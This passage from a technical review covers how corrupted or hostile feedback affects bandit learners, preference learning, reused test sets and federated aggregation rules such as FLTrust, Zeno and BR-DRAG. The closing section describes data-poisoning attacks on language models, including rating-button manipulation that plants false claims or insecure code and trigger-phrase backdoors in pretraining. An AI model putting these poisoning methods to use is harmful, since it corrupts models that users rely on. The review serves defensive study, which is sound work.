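### A limit on total corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) asked in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* how much damage an attacker with a limited budget can do. The budget, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. For yes-or-no ratings, C is the number of rounds attacked.

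Their algorithm runs several elimination procedures side by side and assigns each round to one of them at random. A procedure that gets one round in a thousand encounters, on average, one in a thousand corruptions. It learns slowly but is robust to corruption, and when it drops an option, the faster procedures must drop it too. The developer doesn't need to know C. With two options, regret grows in proportion to C/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

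*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed the division by Δ. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in stages of increasing length. In each stage, it tries options that did badly in the previous stage less often, but it never drops an option completely. It bases its estimates on the previous stage's rewards alone, so the effect of an early attack fades. For m options, its regret is at most on the order of mC plus the usual regret without corruption. With C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the corruption term for two options falls from about 20,000 to 2,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

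No algorithm can do much better than a loss proportional to C. To hide a gap of Δ, an attacker has to change rewards by about Δ per round, so a budget of C lasts about C/Δ rounds. The learner can only guess during that time, and each wrong guess adds Δ to its loss.

If a fixed share λ of feedback is hostile, C equals λT and grows as long as the system runs. The average loss per round then stays on the order of λ, however much feedback the developer collects.

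### An attacker who sees the answer first

Both algorithms assume that the attacker must act before knowing which option the learner will pick. This is unrealistic for a chatbot, whose users see an answer before they rate it. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who see both the choice and the true reward.

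In this attack, the attacker picks a target option and changes the reward to zero whenever the learner tries any other. The learner soon estimates that the target is best and seldom tries the alternatives, so the attacker rarely has to act again. Against any algorithm whose regret normally grows with log T, the expected number of attacks also grows only with log T.

Suppose the developer uses UCB to choose between the two versions, and the attacker wants the worse one to win. UCB tries the better version a little over 400 times in a million rounds. Users would have approved of about 60% of those answers, so the attacker needs only about 250 false ratings to cause a regret of nearly 100,000. For ten million rounds, about 300 are enough. Rangi and colleagues also prove that UCB withstands attacks that grow more slowly than log T, because it occasionally tries every option regardless of the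 rewards.

More exploration increases the budget such attacks need. Rangi and colleagues cite an algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues that an attacker can defeat only with a budget on the order of √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, but its regret is about √T even when nobody attacks. So for a developer who tests new versions on a small share of users, the feedback from that trial needs the most protection.

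### Checking some of the rewards

Rangi and colleagues then let the learner choose to verify the true reward in some rounds. These verified rewards are the trusted set, and k is how many there are.

Their first algorithm, Secure-ETC ("explore, then commit"), verifies every reward until it has identified the best option with a failure probability of at most 1/T. It then picks that option in every remaining round and ignores further feedback. The expected number of verifications for each inferior option is proportional to log T/Δ². Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 for a million rounds and a gap of 0.1. Increasing the rounds to ten million raises it to about 1,600, while halving the gap to 0.05 raises it to about 5,500. Even if the attacker corrupts every unverified reward, the regret is proportional to log T/Δ, as it would be without an attack. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, which mixes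 exploration with use of the best option, gives a similar guarantee. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can restore logarithmic regret with substantially fewer than log T verifications.

Secure-ETC achieves this without any untrusted feedback, so it gives the developer a useful baseline. If there are only a few candidate versions and one is clearly better, a few thousand checks are enough, and user ratings aren't needed.

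Regret can be higher if the number of verifications, k, is fixed and the gap may be small. Against an attacker with an unlimited budget, every algorithm has a regret of at least about T√(m/k) on some problem with m options. For two options, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, this is about 14,000, up to a constant. If each verification counts as much as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

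A third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, uses verified rewards to limit how far the untrusted feedback can move its estimates. It verifies a fixed number of rewards for each option and averages them. If the average of the observed rewards falls outside a range around the verified average, the algorithm replaces the observed average with the nearest end of the range. With 5,000 verified rewards per option and 95% confidence, the range extends about two percentage points either way, plus a small allowance that depends on the estimated gap.

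Apart from the usual regret without corruption, the guarantee is a regret of about

min(C, T/√k),

ignoring logarithms and the number of options. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, T/√k is 10,000. The verified rewards therefore start to improve the guarantee when more than about 1% of the feedback is hostile. In general the switch comes at λ = 1/√k, the same threshold as for estimating a single average.

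This last guarantee again requires the attacker to act before seeing the learner's choice. Rangi and colleagues sketch an extension to attackers who see that choice first, but the learner must know C. They leave the case of unknown C open.

These algorithms treat each option as a black box, so they can choose between large neural networks as well as between small models. But they assume a fixed list of options whose average rewards don't change. A developer who retrains every five hours keeps adding new options, and users' tastes may shift while the comparison is running. The algorithms also need verification to reveal the true reward, which is difficult on questions of taste.

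### Learning from comparisons

Training on preferences means learning a score for answers the model has never given, so the developer can't treat every answer as a separate option. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) models this as a contextual duelling bandit. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a user's question, picks two answers and receives a preference between them. An attacker sees both answers and the user's true preference, and can reverse up to C preferences in total.

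Their algorithm weights each comparison according to how much evidence the learner already has about the kind of difference between the two answers. Suppose thousands of earlier comparisons involved differences in length but only three involved medical accuracy. A new comparison about medical accuracy could then change the estimate a great deal, so the algorithm gives it less weight. This limits what an attacker can gain by targeting subjects on which the learner has little evidence.

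The method assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features. Its regret is at most on the order of

(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features and a million rounds, the two terms are equal at C = √T = 1,000, so the learner can tolerate about 1,000 reversed preferences without much extra loss.

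That is only 0.1% of the feedback, and the share falls as the system keeps running. At 100 million rounds, √T is 10,000, or 0.01% of the feedback. A developer who doesn't know C can set a higher tolerance and accept more regret, but the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds that tolerance. Even if C is known, the corruption term alone reaches T when the hostile share is 1/d, or 1% with 100 features, and the bound is not useful beyond that point.

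The factor 1/κ can be large. When one answer is much better than the other, nearly everyone prefers it, so the curve is almost flat and votes give little information about the size of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if scores can differ by up to 6, then 1/κ is about 400. Di and colleagues remove this factor from the main term for the Bradley–Terry curve, but it remains in the corruption term because the attacker can target comparisons where the curve is flattest. In their experiments on synthetic data, the new algorithm did better than earlier ones.

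Corruption does even more harm when training focuses on rare bad outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) trains for the average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. At 5%, the chance term in its bound is about 4.5 times as large as when training for the overall average, and the corruption term is 20 times as large.

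Shi and colleagues study bias instead of reversed votes. In their model, s sources, such as annotators or automated judges, all rate every comparison. Each source's probability of preferring an answer may differ from the ideal one, but these differences add up to at most ω over all T rounds. Their algorithm has regret of about √(T/s) + ω, and no method can substantially improve on this. Adding sources therefore reduces only the first term.

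Ignoring the bias can greatly increase regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which a learner that pools all the ratings equally has a regret of about ω√T. With a million rounds, 100 sources and ω = 500, that is 500,000 instead of about 600, even though the average bias is only 0.05 percentage points per comparison. The pooled learner becomes confident in a slightly wrong estimate and keeps choosing the options that rank highest under it. But if flattery shifts every comparison by five points, ω is 50,000 and keeps growing with T, so even the best algorithm loses about 0.05 per round indefinitely. A trusted set could reveal such a bias, but none of these methods for comparisons uses one.

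### A test of attack and defence

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must plan a series of actions. The learner compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference many times, converts the new behaviour's share of wins into a reward, and trains on it. The attacker leaves comparisons about a target behaviour alone and replaces the rest with results that make those other behaviours look worthless. Yang and colleagues prove that the learner will then adopt the target. In a simulated 11-by-11 grid where moving right earned the most reward, the attack taught the learner to move down.

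Their defence assumes a known limit, C, on how many comparisons the attacker can reverse for each behaviour. It uses more comparisons and raises every estimated reward slightly, with the largest increases for behaviours that seem bad, so that the learner keeps trying them. In the grid, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an ordinary learner that was not attacked.

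This result is much weaker than it looks. With the settings that Yang and colleagues report, their formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each combination of square and action, and the attacker could reverse about 5 million of them, or less than one in a million. The test confirms the theorem for a negligible attack, but provides little evidence about an attacker who controls even 0.1% of the feedback.

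### From linear scores to neural networks

These guarantees for learning from comparisons don't extend to training large networks. Even without an attack and ignoring κ, the bound of Di and colleagues becomes informative only when the number of comparisons T exceeds about d². For a reward model with 4,096 fixed features, that would be about 17 million comparisons, or roughly an hour of requests to Cursor's autocomplete model. If d were the number of weights in a billion-weight network, it would be about 10^18 comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and fixed, but training such a network changes them.

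Shi and colleagues extend their analysis beyond linear models, but the bound then depends on the complexity of the whole model class, and the algorithm needs a solver for a difficult optimisation problem in every round. Work closer to real language models usually assumes a fixed dataset. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of maliciously flipped preference labels, but this does not cover an attacker who responds to each retrained model.

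Testing avoids these difficulties because a guarantee about a release gate depends on how the developer chose the test items and used the results, not on the size of the network.

### Using the same trusted test repeatedly

Suppose the developer tests a version on k random trusted items and measures how often it fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured rate is wrong by τ or more is at most 2exp(−2τ²k). Measuring the rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence therefore takes

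k = ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,600 items.

To be 95% confident about all 1,752 versions in a year, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. This replaces 2/0.05 with 2 × 1,752/0.05 and raises k to about 14,000. Because k grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, the developer can use one test set for a whole year of releases.

The calculation is valid only if the developer chose all the versions before seeing any test results. In practice, developers look at a score, change the model and test it again. Each new version then depends on the test items, and the scores gradually become too optimistic.

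As an extreme example, suppose a test has 14,000 yes-or-no items, and a developer tests 1,752 models that answer at random. About half will score slightly below 50% by chance. The developer reverses every answer from those models, then combines all 1,752 into a final model that answers by majority vote. The final model would score about 61% on the test, because each of the 1,752 now scores slightly above 50% on those items, but it would still be right only half the time on new items. The test score is off by 11 points, while the calculation for versions chosen in advance gave a maximum error of 2 points.

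*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to limit this effect. The developer keeps one test set that engineers can study freely and a second that only an algorithm, Thresholdout, can access. When the developer asks how often a version fails, Thresholdout calculates the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the answer from the open set, so the developer learns only that the two sets agree. If they differ by more, it returns the answer from the protected set with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

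Until then, every answer is within τ of the truth with high probability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with k, as long as the number of times the developer overfits the open set (tunes the model to its particular items) grows more slowly than k². But the constants are very large. For 1,752 questions, an error of 2 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the published formula requires about 45 million protected items. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

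A release gate needs much less because it only has to report "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues prove a separate result for tests that give one-bit answers and rarely fail. The developer learns almost nothing about the test items from a long run of passes, so later versions can depend on them in only a few ways. If at most one version fails before the developer replaces the test, there are only 1,752 possible histories of passes and failures before the year's last version. The developer can account for all of them when applying Hoeffding's inequality. The next table applies this argument to an error of 2 points.

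| Use of the test | Trusted items for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One version | 4,600 |
| 1,752 versions chosen in advance | 14,000 |
| 1,752 versions, pass or fail only, at most 1 failure | 23,000 |
| 1,752 versions, pass or fail only, at most 10 failures | 88,000 |
| A new test for each of 1,752 versions (95% for each separately) | 8 million |

For this to work, engineers must not see a version's scores or which items it failed, so they need a separate set to find out what went wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and using each old one for development once a new one replaces it. Developers who keep retraining need new test sets anyway, because trusted labels go out of date.

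Real test sets have withstood reuse better than the theory guarantees. When researchers collected new test images for two heavily used collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, models scored 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images, not to reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that models with better scores on the old images also did better on the new ones, and suggests that reuse does less harm when the models resemble each other. Successive versions of a chatbot do resemble each other, but *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) attributes part of the protection to the large number of possible answers, and a pass-or-fail item has only two.

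### Finding rare failures

Detecting that a failure exists takes fewer checks than measuring its rate. If a version fails in 2% of cases, the chance that k random checks all miss the failure is 0.98^k, which drops below 5% at k = 149. If it fails in one case in a thousand, reaching the same 5% takes about 3,000 checks. A model that manipulates only 2% of users also takes 149 checks to detect, provided that each check covers a different random user and the checker always recognises manipulation. If checkers miss half of the cases, or the model manipulates those users only half the time, the developer needs 299 checks.

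These checks must use random samples of real conversations, since the developer's own questions may never trigger the behaviour. Checking 149 conversations for each of 1,752 versions would take about 261,000 checks a year. If a failure persists across versions, the developer can spread the checks over several of them. After 15 versions, or about three days, ten new checks per version would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of conversations, but users would be exposed to it in the meantime.

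## Filtering updates with a trusted reference: experiments in federated learning

A trusted set can also filter feedback by what that feedback would do to the model. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, the resulting change in the weights. The server then combines the updates into one with a formula called an aggregation rule. The server never sees the data behind an update, so a hostile client, called a Byzantine participant, can send any numbers.

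*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which learns in this way to predict the next word. Google's employees typed on Gboard to create a trusted dataset.

### Rules without a trusted set

The simplest aggregation rule is to average the clients' updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. But a single client can ruin an average. If 99 clients propose changing a model parameter by 1 and the hundredth proposes −199, the unweighted average is −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

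The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each weight separately. The median uses the middle value of all the proposals, which is still 1 in this example. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects up to 20 of 100 clients to be hostile, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 78 nearest neighbours, then applies only the update with the smallest total.

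All of these rules look for values far from the rest, so they need an honest majority. If 60 of 100 clients send the same false update, the updates from the 40 honest clients become the outliers. Similarly, attackers with half of the votes can hide what honest users prefer.

Even an honest majority may not be enough to protect the model. Honest updates differ because clients have different data, so malicious updates can go undetected among them. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate on handwritten digits to 90%, no better than guessing, although only 10% of the clients were malicious.

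### How FLTrust works

Cao and colleagues give the server a trusted set, normally of 100 examples, and let it train on them as if it were a client. This produces the server's own update, g_0. The server then gives each client's update, g_i, a trust score. The score is the cosine of the angle between g_i and g_0, or zero if the cosine is negative:

s_i = max(0, g_i · g_0 / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_0‖)).

Next, the server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g_0, so that no client gains influence by sending huge numbers. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights:

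g = Σ s_i (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ s_i.

The server uses its own update only as a reference and leaves it out of the average. It also doesn't need the number of hostile clients as an input.

Suppose a model has just two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). One honest client and two attackers send updates.

| Client | Update sent | Trust score | Rescaled update | Score × rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
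| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.48) |
| First attacker | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second attacker | (3, −4) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.36, −0.48) |

The last column adds up to (1, 0), and dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives (0.71, 0). A plain average would have given (−2.07, −1.13), so the rule has prevented a much worse update. The first attacker has no effect, but the second exactly cancels the honest client's contribution to the second weight. A trusted set gives no protection in directions it doesn't cover, and here the server's own update leaves the second weight unchanged, so the trusted examples contain no information about which way that weight should move.

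This matters more in large models. An update at angle θ to the server's adds cos²θ in the server's direction, which is never negative, so attackers can slow progress in that direction but can't reverse it. The update also adds cos θ sin θ perpendicular to that direction, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 45 degrees. In a network with many weights, even honest updates may be nearly perpendicular to the server's. If their cosine is typically 0.1, each honest client adds about 0.1 in a perpendicular direction, while an attacker who knows the server's update can add 0.5.

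Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error that holds for any number of attackers. They assume that the clients' data follow the same distribution as the trusted set and that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has a simple bowl shape. The proof relies on showing that the combined update differs from the ideal one by at most three times the server's own error plus twice the length of the ideal update. This intermediate result is weak because an update in exactly the wrong direction could satisfy it, so the case for FLTrust rests on its experiments.

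### Results with 100 trusted examples

The experiments covered six datasets: handwritten digits divided among the clients in two ways, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), tissue images from cancer patients, and phone sensor readings from 30 people. Most experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and every other client's update. The following table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10.

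| Attack | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Designed against Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Designed against trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Designed against FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

On all six datasets, FLTrust's overall error rate under attacks meant to raise it was at most four percentage points higher than that of averaging without an attack. Cao and colleagues also tried a backdoor attack, which teaches the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded every time against averaging, 96% of the time against the median and the trimmed mean, and 2% of the time against FLTrust.

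FLTrust also worked without an honest majority. When 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset, its error under the attack designed against it stayed close to that of averaging with no attack.

Including the untrusted clients greatly reduced the error. On the digits that Cao and colleagues divided unevenly among clients, training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust and 6% for FLTrust under its worst attack. Increasing the trusted set from 100 to 500 examples helped only slightly.

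Each part of the rule was necessary. On the same digits, keeping negative scores raised the error to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% with one. Without rescaling, the backdoor attack, which sends very large updates, raised the overall error to 94%. When the server's own update was added to the average with a full score of 1, the error reached 94% under the attack designed against FLTrust, compared with 7% without an attack. Cao and colleagues suggest that the small trusted set outweighs honest clients, but this hardly explains such a large increase.

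### When the trusted set is biased

In these tests, the trusted examples were a random sample of the overall training data. Cao and colleagues then drew a growing share of them from a single class, such as one digit. With ten classes, a representative set has 10% of its examples in each.

| Share of trusted set from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
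| Digits, attack designed against FLTrust | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed against FLTrust | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias in the trusted set does little harm, but a strong one may go unnoticed until somebody attacks. When 60% of the trusted set comes from one class, the error on CIFAR-10 rises by three points without an attack, which a developer might easily accept, but by 48 points under attack. *XFED*, a 2026 paper on a new attack, also found that, on shopping data, a more biased trusted set lowered FLTrust's accuracy and made it easier to attack.

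### Scoring updates by their effect on trusted examples

FLTrust compares directions, but a server can also apply each update provisionally and see whether the model does better on trusted examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use the score

(trusted loss before the update) − (trusted loss after it) − ρ × (length of the update)²,

where ρ is a small constant that penalises large updates. The server discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the others. This can work with only one honest client, because every update that the server keeps scores at least as well as some honest one. However, the server must discard at least as many updates as there are hostile clients, so it needs an upper limit on their number.

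Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The faulty clients either trained on wrong labels or sent their updates with the sign reversed. When they were in the majority, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every test, though more slowly than without faults. The server used four trusted examples per round, but it draws new ones each time, so 25 rounds use 100. Like the manager in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the server chooses them only after everyone else has finished.

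None of these faults was designed to defeat Zeno, and the two-weight example suggests that an attack designed to do so could succeed. If the trusted loss falls in proportion to how far the model moves in the server's direction, then with the settings of Xie and colleagues (a step size of 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005), the honest update scores 0.08, the first attacker's −1.05 and the second attacker's 0.29. A server that discards two updates would keep only the second attacker's. On a real model, the benefit of a very long step would level off, which would lower the second attacker's score. Even so, FLTrust's rescaling is the more reliable protection against oversized updates.

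### Later tests of FLTrust

FLTrust has done worse in other researchers' experiments. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) tested it with 100 trusted examples and 40 clients, 10 of them malicious. The network was smaller and reached 65.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Accuracy was 62.2% under an attack designed against FLTrust, but averaged 20.9% under a general-purpose attack called "a little is enough", which shifts each weight by an amount within the normal spread of honest updates. A general-purpose attack can therefore do more damage than one designed against a specific rule, so surviving the designed attack is limited evidence that the rule is safe.

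The backdoor attack succeeded between 62% and 99.9% of the time in these tests, compared with at most 3% in the original ones. The two studies used different networks and training settings, which may explain part of the gap. Backdoors should also worry users of a trusted reference more than other attacks, because if no trusted image contains the attacker's pattern, the server's update carries no direct information about how the model should respond to it.

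Cosine scores may also become less useful as training goes on. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that honest updates eventually consist mostly of noise, so about half of them point away from the average update. A hostile update that imitates this noise then gets the same scores as an honest one. This argument concerns comparisons with the average update, but it probably applies to a trusted reference too. Once a model fits its 100 trusted examples almost perfectly, they produce a very small update in a largely random direction.

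Another problem, noted in *FoggyTrust* (2026), is that an honest client can get a low score just because its data differ from the trusted set. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes how honest clients train so that their updates agree more closely. It also bases each score on only 30% of the weights, chosen because their changes are large or unusual, and lets an outside organisation hold the trusted set if the server has no suitable data.

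When half of the clients sent random noise, this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.6%, from 85.8% without an attack. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 49.9%, and from 74.0% to 34.4% when clients had very different data. The researchers report that the network had more than 20 million weights. In a network that large, a random update typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.0002 with the server's update. FLTrust's poor result is therefore surprising, because it should almost ignore random updates unless honest clients' scores were nearly as low.

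The trusted set may explain some of the results with very different data. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the set had 382 images, 79% from one class, and earlier tests with biased trusted sets had shown that FLTrust fails under such conditions. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accuracy does not directly measure their defence, because their method improves training even without an attack. Stronger evidence for the defence comes from a test in which 70% of clients reversed half of the changes in their updates. The method kept an accuracy of 66.7%, while the same training with plain averaging fell to 19.7%.

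### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a rule called BR-DRAG that pulls each update towards the server's instead of reducing its weight. The corrected update is

v_i = (1 − h_i)(‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i + h_i g_0, where h_i = c(1 − cos θ_i).

Here θ_i is the angle between the client's update and the server's, and c sets the strength of the correction. With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an update in the server's direction keeps its direction, a perpendicular one moves halfway towards the server's, and one in the opposite direction becomes a copy of the server's. The server gives all the corrected updates equal weight.

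In the two-weight example, the honest update becomes (0.82, 0.54), the first attacker's (1, 0) and the second attacker's (0.68, −0.64). Their average is (0.83, −0.03). The model makes more progress in the trusted direction than under FLTrust, but the second attacker still slightly more than cancels the honest client's contribution to the other weight. BR-DRAG should do better in large networks. If honest updates have a cosine of 0.1 with the server's, an attacker can push perpendicular to the server's update only about 1.2 times as hard as an honest client, compared with five times under FLTrust. Attackers would then need to be nearly as numerous as honest clients to outweigh them in directions that the trusted set doesn't cover.

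Xiao and colleagues tested the rule with 40 clients, 30% of them malicious. When the malicious clients reversed their updates, the rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than FLTrust's by 13.4% and 9.8% at two levels of difference between clients' data. Training still converged when 60% of the clients were malicious.

These margins probably overstate BR-DRAG's advantage over the original FLTrust. Xiao and colleagues' formula for FLTrust replaces each client's direction with the server's, so clients affect only the length of the step. In a fairer comparison, they put FLTrust's clipped scores into their own system, and BR-DRAG still did better. But unlike the original FLTrust, this version didn't divide by the sum of the scores, so it took shorter steps whenever the scores were low.

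BR-DRAG also had 3,000 trusted examples, 30 times as many as in the FLTrust experiments. That was more than the average client had, which was about 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues shrank the trusted set, corrupted up to 10% of it, or removed three classes from it. With 5% of the set corrupted, BR-DRAG did about as well as their version of FLTrust with clean data.

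A few thousand trusted examples may be easy to obtain if the developer already has clean data from an earlier stage of training. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a system that sets aside 1,000 images from its clean first stage and uses them for FLTrust during later training on clients' data.

### From clients to people who rate answers

If a developer used one of these rules to filter each account's ratings, an attacker would have less freedom than in federated learning, because users choose only their ratings and the developer does the training. To produce an update like (3, −4), the attacker would have to find answers whose ratings push the weights in that direction. Cao and colleagues note that false updates do more damage than false data, so a hostile rater may be able to do less damage than the attackers in the federated experiments.

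A trusted reference might also help when users share a preference for flattery. If the trusted set includes comparisons in which checkers preferred a frank answer to a flattering one, the server's update will tend to point away from flattery, and FLTrust will reduce or remove the weight of updates that favour it. These experiments don't test this, because their honest clients had correct labels.

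In most of the FLTrust experiments, each client had around 500 or 600 labelled images. Ratings provide much less information per person. A user who leaves three ratings a year produces an update that is mostly noise, so its cosine similarity with the trusted update will be close to zero whether or not the user is honest. The developer would have to score groups of users instead, and attackers can join those groups.

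Coverage is also harder for a chatbot. With ten classes, 100 trusted examples provide about ten of each. In the biased CIFAR-10 test, the defence had largely failed by the time each of the other nine classes had only four or five trusted examples. If a chatbot handles 1,000 kinds of request and needs ten trusted ratings for each, the trusted set must contain 10,000 ratings. Nobody has tested whether this ratio holds for language models, and responses to a single kind of request can have many different faults.

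Federated methods can learn from private conversations while leaving the data on the user's device. But FLTrust normally requires the server to examine each client's update, which may reveal some of the data behind it. In *RFLPA*, Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) use cryptography to calculate the trust scores, so the server can read the scores and the combined update but not the individual updates. They report more than 75% less communication and computation than the leading earlier method of this kind.

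The hardest difference to overcome is that honest users want different things. In the image experiments, clients may have had different mixtures of pictures, but every honest client agreed on what counted as a cat. With a chatbot, an honest expert who wants short answers and an honest beginner who wants full explanations can produce opposite updates. If the developer's staff prefer full explanations, FLTrust will discard the expert's feedback, and BR-DRAG will turn it into support for the staff's preference. A developer could avoid this by filtering only feedback on matters that staff can check, such as factual accuracy, and handling questions of taste separately.

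## How few malicious users can change a language model

Most of the guarantees so far depend on the share of feedback that is hostile. By the 1/√k rule, for example, a developer with 100 trusted items could accept up to 10% false ratings, so 200 false ratings among a million would hardly matter. But experiments on language models suggest that 200 can be enough for an attack to succeed, because an attacker often wants to change what a model says about a single subject, and very few of the other ratings may concern that subject.

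### An attack through the rating buttons

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with no more access than any other user. The attacker can only choose prompts and rate the answers the model writes, which seems to leave little room for teaching the model anything new.

The attacker gets around this with prompts that make the model about equally likely to state a true claim or a false one, and then approves of the false one. The false claim has to appear sometimes for the attacker to approve of it, but approval would teach the model little if it appeared every time. When Hillel and colleagues tested such prompts, GPT-5 made the false claim 43% of the time, and two much smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, made it 47% and 68% of the time.

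They then trained Zephyr-7B on simulated feedback, mainly with KTO. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The test questions did not include the attacker's instructions. Some were a choice between a true and a false answer, and others were open-ended.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's examples | Test | Poisoned answers |
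|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional entity | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51–65% (5% before) |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% (34% before) |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ones | Multiple choice | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Fictional entity or fake news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | Little effect |
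| False claims, largest test | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Fictional entity, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| Fictional entity, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

The two rows on multiple-choice questions about fake news are the best evidence that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. From one row to the other, the number of false ratings halved and their share fell tenfold, but the rise above the original 34% shrank only from 47 points to 39.

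The attack had a much weaker effect on answers to open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. A two-option question forces the model to pick one of the claims, while an open question lets it fall back on what it learned before. It nearly always did so with false facts and news, but not with insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to override its knowledge with a new claim. If so, coding assistants are more exposed to this attack than the multiple-choice figures for false facts suggest.

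The 11% with DPO is far below the 51–65% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable. A later experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) may help explain the difference. Models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the preferred one. DPO is not resistant in general, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small model that reads images succeeded about 80% of the time on one task with 8% poisoned data. The KTO results may be more relevant anyway, since most chatbot users rate single answers.

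Malicious users could still influence a model if the rating buttons were removed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents a method that trains on users' follow-up messages, and acknowledges that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence for measuring poison by the number of samples comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected largely from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data, aiming to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish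 whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

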